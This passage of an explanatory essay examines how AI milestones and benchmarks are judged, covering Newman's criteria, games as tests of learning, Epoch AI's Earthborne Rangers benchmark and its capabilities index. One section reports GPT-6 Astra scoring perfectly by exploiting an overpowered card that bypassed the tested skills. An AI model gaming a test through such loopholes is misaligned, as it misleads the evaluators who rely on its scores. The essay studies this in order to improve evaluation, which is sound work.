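| Beat a player rated 2700 from the moves alone | yes | no | not always | the rating list, number of games and time limit, whether the human sees the board, and whether the model may run code |
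| Win half of all runs at a set difficulty | yes | partly | not always | the character, the number of runs and the pass mark |
| Learn almost any new video game | no | no | no | 20 games that a judge picks after the developer submits the system, a time limit for each, and a pass mark such as 18 |
| Tell two colas apart | yes | no | not always | 30 rounds of three cups, a pass mark of 16, and matching cups from different bottles |
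| Name any drink | partly | no | no | a catalogue from which the judge draws at random, and a rule on whether "cola" is specific enough |
| Taste like a sommelier | no | no | no | a list of the sommelier's tasks, and working sommeliers who take the same tests |

Some of these milestones can be judged from a few numbers. If the win-rate milestone requires at least 50 wins in 100 runs, a system with a true win rate of 60% will pass 98% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% will pass about 3% of the time. A system with a true rate of 50% will pass only slightly more often than it fails, but everyone will agree on whether it passed.

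The comparison with a ten-year-old is harder to judge. Ajeya Cotra had no figures for children when she judged that AI had reached this milestone, so another judge could reasonably have disagreed. Somebody could get figures by timing 30 children, but the hours a child needs are only part of what people mean by playing well. They might also expect a good player to learn the next game faster.

The sommelier milestone has the same problem, but worse. A sommelier recommends wines to go with a meal, notices faulty bottles, and describes a wine so that the customer knows what to expect. Testing each skill separately would make the claim easier to check but also narrower, since a machine might pass every test and still leave people doubting that it could taste wine as a sommelier does.

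### Newman's criteria

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 post by the software engineer Steve Newman, is about this trade-off. Newman thinks that a good milestone should:

- be clear and easy to evaluate
- indicate real impact on the economy and society
- test the ability people care about, not a proxy (an easier test that stands in for it)
- have no degenerate solutions, which satisfy the wording but miss the point

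The three questions cover only the first of these criteria. A milestone can pass all three and still be trivial.

Newman mainly argues that proxies tend to be easier for AI than the abilities they stand for. Early researchers wanted to know whether a computer could reason, which was hard to measure, so they asked whether it could play good chess. Chess seemed to require reasoning, and anyone could see who had won. But a program could play well by searching through moves and scoring the resulting positions, without any general ability to reason. Similarly, GPT-4 passed the bar exam, in Newman's view by memorising a huge amount of text, but still lacked skills a lawyer needs, such as a reliable memory and the ability to stick to known facts.

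Newman thinks the features that make a proxy convenient also make it unreliable. A chessboard is a small, closed world, and an exam question contains everything the candidate is supposed to consider, so a method that works under those conditions may fail outside them.

Reaching a milestone is stronger evidence of general reasoning ability when systems without that ability would rarely reach it. Suppose an observer thinks a system has a 50% chance of having the ability, and that a system with it would reach the milestone 90% of the time. If systems without the ability would succeed only 5% of the time, a success raises the observer's estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or 95%. If they would succeed 80% of the time, the estimate rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. The 5% figure might have seemed reasonable for chess before strong search programs showed that it was far too low.

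Degenerate solutions weaken the evidence in the same way. Racter, a computer program, had a book published in 1984, so a milestone for the first published book by an AI would have been met before most people had heard of language models. Newman quotes a passage from the book about a jackal watching an aloof crow, and doubts that anyone would have published it if a person had written it.

The historical part of Newman's case is less convincing. He observes that AI has often exceeded expectations on artificial problems, while self-driving cars consistently fell short. But by early 2023, AI had progressed more slowly in games than researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected, and faster in writing and coding, which are much closer to paid work. This doesn't undermine his argument, which requires only that a system can succeed at a proxy, such as a game, without having the ability the proxy is meant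 to measure.

His remedy is to use real tasks with economic value. For example, he proposes measuring the share of open requests for improvements to free software that an AI system can handle. But as AI improves, people will use it to deal with the easy requests, leaving only the ones it can't do, so the share will always be close to zero. Jobs on freelance websites would change in the same way.

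Newman concedes that most of his milestones have flaws and that only two seem to meet all the criteria: excelling at the Putnam mathematics contest and doing the laundry in a random house. The Putnam is an odd choice because, like the bar exam, it gives all the necessary information on the paper. Laundry is a better example because two strangers can agree on whether the clothes are clean, and the developers can't prepare for a house they have never seen.

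### The case for games

Some researchers think games reveal more than Newman's chess example suggests. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, told the university that games are interesting tests for AI because "they reflect so much of human thinking." He noted that a language model playing Pokémon must first work out what the pixels mean. Opus 4.6 had trouble with this when it mistook a floor switch for a decoration.

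Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) argues that learning a game is a reasonable proxy for learning a job, because both involve figuring something out from scratch. A system that could do this would be more useful than one limited to what it learned in training. It would also be harder to test for dangerous abilities, since it could acquire them after its release. Mantell and Stewart add that a video game can test how well a model handles a long, complex task.

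Most of this information comes from the play rather than the final result. A long run records thousands of decisions, so an observer can see whether the model corrects its notes or repeats a mistake for a week. ARC Prize counts the actions a model takes in its puzzle games because completion alone doesn't show how efficiently the model learned. The case for games is therefore much stronger for benchmarks that record how a system plays than for milestones that record only whether it won.

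Games can also expose a lack of understanding, provided that testers look beyond the easy cases. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* describes a study of Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from heaps. In the usual version, whoever takes the last match wins, and there is an exact rule for the best move. A player writes the size of each heap in binary and leaves an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, for example, the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1:

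```
before:  3 = 011   4 = 100   5 = 101   (middle column has one 1)
after:   1 = 001   4 = 100   5 = 101   (every column is even)
```

Because the best move is always known, the researchers could check an agent's choices in any position. Heavily trained agents could do well on small boards but still missed some of the best moves, and on larger boards their predictions were close to random. An observer who saw only wins on small boards might have concluded that an agent had learned the rule. The agents were trained on the game, so the result is not evidence about frontier language models, whose training data may include textbooks that state the rule.

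### Learning to play *Earthborne Rangers*

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the best test of whether games measure learning. The player is a ranger exploring a wilderness, and almost everything in the game happens through cards. A model normally plays the first five days of the story ten times. It can experiment in the first eight playthroughs, and its score is the better of the last two. The score counts objectives, such as completed missions, up to a maximum of 21. The model has the rulebook, a card lookup tool, and a map, and it can keep notes between playthroughs.

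Poor tactics shorten the player's day. Obstacles and hostile animals cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play takes 3.5 and gets about five. In Epoch's July 2026 report, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 fatigue per round and got fewer than eight rounds a day. With a written strategy guide, models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide that helped more.

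A model that plays well from the start can also get a high score without learning anything. Epoch therefore compares the score after ten playthroughs with the score from a separate run of only two, and calls the difference a learning score. In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Ou nonetheless names three other models as the first to improve substantially, perhaps because the settings differed.

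For comparison, Epoch recruited 15 people through its benchmark creators' personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out, and the best of the remaining 13 achieved all 21 objectives. The median of 13 people is a rough standard, but most claims about "human level" are based on less evidence.

The benchmark does well on the three questions, because software counts the objectives and Epoch publishes the rules. But scores still depend heavily on the test conditions. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the harness summarised the model's history at 250,000 tokens rather than near the context window's limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier summary. A model's rank could therefore depend on a harness setting unrelated to the game.

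Epoch hired Generality Labs to audit the first version of the benchmark. The auditors found the game "extremely well constructed", but would say only that it "may measure continual learning". One of their criticisms was that the setup understated what the models could do. They also found that models left contradictions in their notes. Epoch refused to force models to reorganise their notes because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

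GPT-6 Astra's results then showed that a perfect score can mislead. According to *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI staff page that summarises the researcher's reports, Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let the player avoid much of the fatigue and travel that Epoch wanted to test. Earlier models had used it, but none had discovered its power. Epoch banned the card in September 2026.

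Whether this was a degenerate solution is debatable. The card was legal, the best human player had used it too, and finding it was a real discovery. But with the card, Astra didn't have to be good at managing fatigue and travel. Astra had still achieved all 21 objectives, but once Epoch found out about the card, the claim that Astra had mastered the game's tactics lost most of its support.

### Comparing the game with a general index

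Epoch also compares scores on *Earthborne Rangers* with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test, because it is meant to capture a broad ability and not a specific skill. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

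C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together, so it can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' scores connect the tests. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

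Epoch's chart plots each model's *Earthborne Rangers* score against its index value, with a line showing the score predicted from the index. Epoch gives no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the agreement is uncertain, but its written reports describe loose agreement. In July, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, as their index values would suggest. But GPT-5.2 was plausibly about as good at the game as GPT-5.5, although Epoch warns that these estimates are noisy.

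Astra's results with the overpowered card departed most clearly from the trend. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives its index value as 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. No one would have predicted a sudden run of perfect scores from those values. Some habits of play also went against the trend. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2 tried four to five times as many different decks as the newer Opus 4.8, even though choosing a good deck may be the most important decision in the game.

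Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because the index already includes the game. Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks in the index, including *Earthborne Rangers*, Chess Puzzles, Mystery Game Puzzles and BALROG. If the index were a simple average of 59 unrelated benchmarks with equal spread, each would still correlate with the average at 1/√59, or 0.13. But Epoch includes models with as few as four scores, and with four benchmarks the correlation would be 1/√4, or 0.5. Epoch could avoid the problem by calculating the index without any games and then comparing it with the game scores.

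A bigger problem is that newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks are likely to rise together, even if they measure unrelated abilities. Children's shoe size and vocabulary are correlated for a similar reason, since both increase with age. It would be more informative to check whether, among models released within a few months of each other, those with higher index values also play better.

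The chart also leaves out learning, which the defenders of games care about most, because it uses the final score instead of the learning score. Epoch attributed the progress it saw up to July to better first attempts. A correlation with the index would therefore show that generally capable models play this game well, but not that the game measures learning. To test that, Epoch would have to plot the index against the learning scores. The relationship may also differ for other games. Results in Pokémon battles, for example, were almost unrelated to results on 49 standard benchmarks.

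### Why one feat is not enough

Suppose scores on a game had a strong correlation, 0.8, with a general index. A model one standard deviation above average at the game would have a predicted index value 0.8 standard deviations above average. If both measures followed a bell curve, the 95% range around that prediction would run from 0.4 standard deviations below average to 2.0 above. The correlation would describe a large group of models well but leave a lot of doubt about any one of them.

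A single feat provides even less information than a score on the game, because it reduces the score to a pass or a fail, and people usually hear about it because the system passed. A correlation also describes only the systems in the sample, here general-purpose models that companies train in broadly similar ways, so it provides no evidence about Stockfish or Jev. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index value and still be very capable in its own field.

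The index is much better evidence of general ability than any one feat, but large differences between skills can be lost in a single number. When Astra's overall value was 166, its values were 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Fable 5.1 had a lower overall value than Astra but a higher one for software engineering, at 167.

Even the highest index values don't show that a model can do a particular job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, scored 65% on average. Models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, and worst where they had to design an informative experiment or interpret the results.

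Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these newer models didn't meet Epoch's standard for employees either, although they lead the index. The tasks come from a single organisation whose staff also set the standard, so the results may not apply to other workplaces. The results fit Newman's argument, though, because the models were weakest on the work that is hardest to turn into a test.
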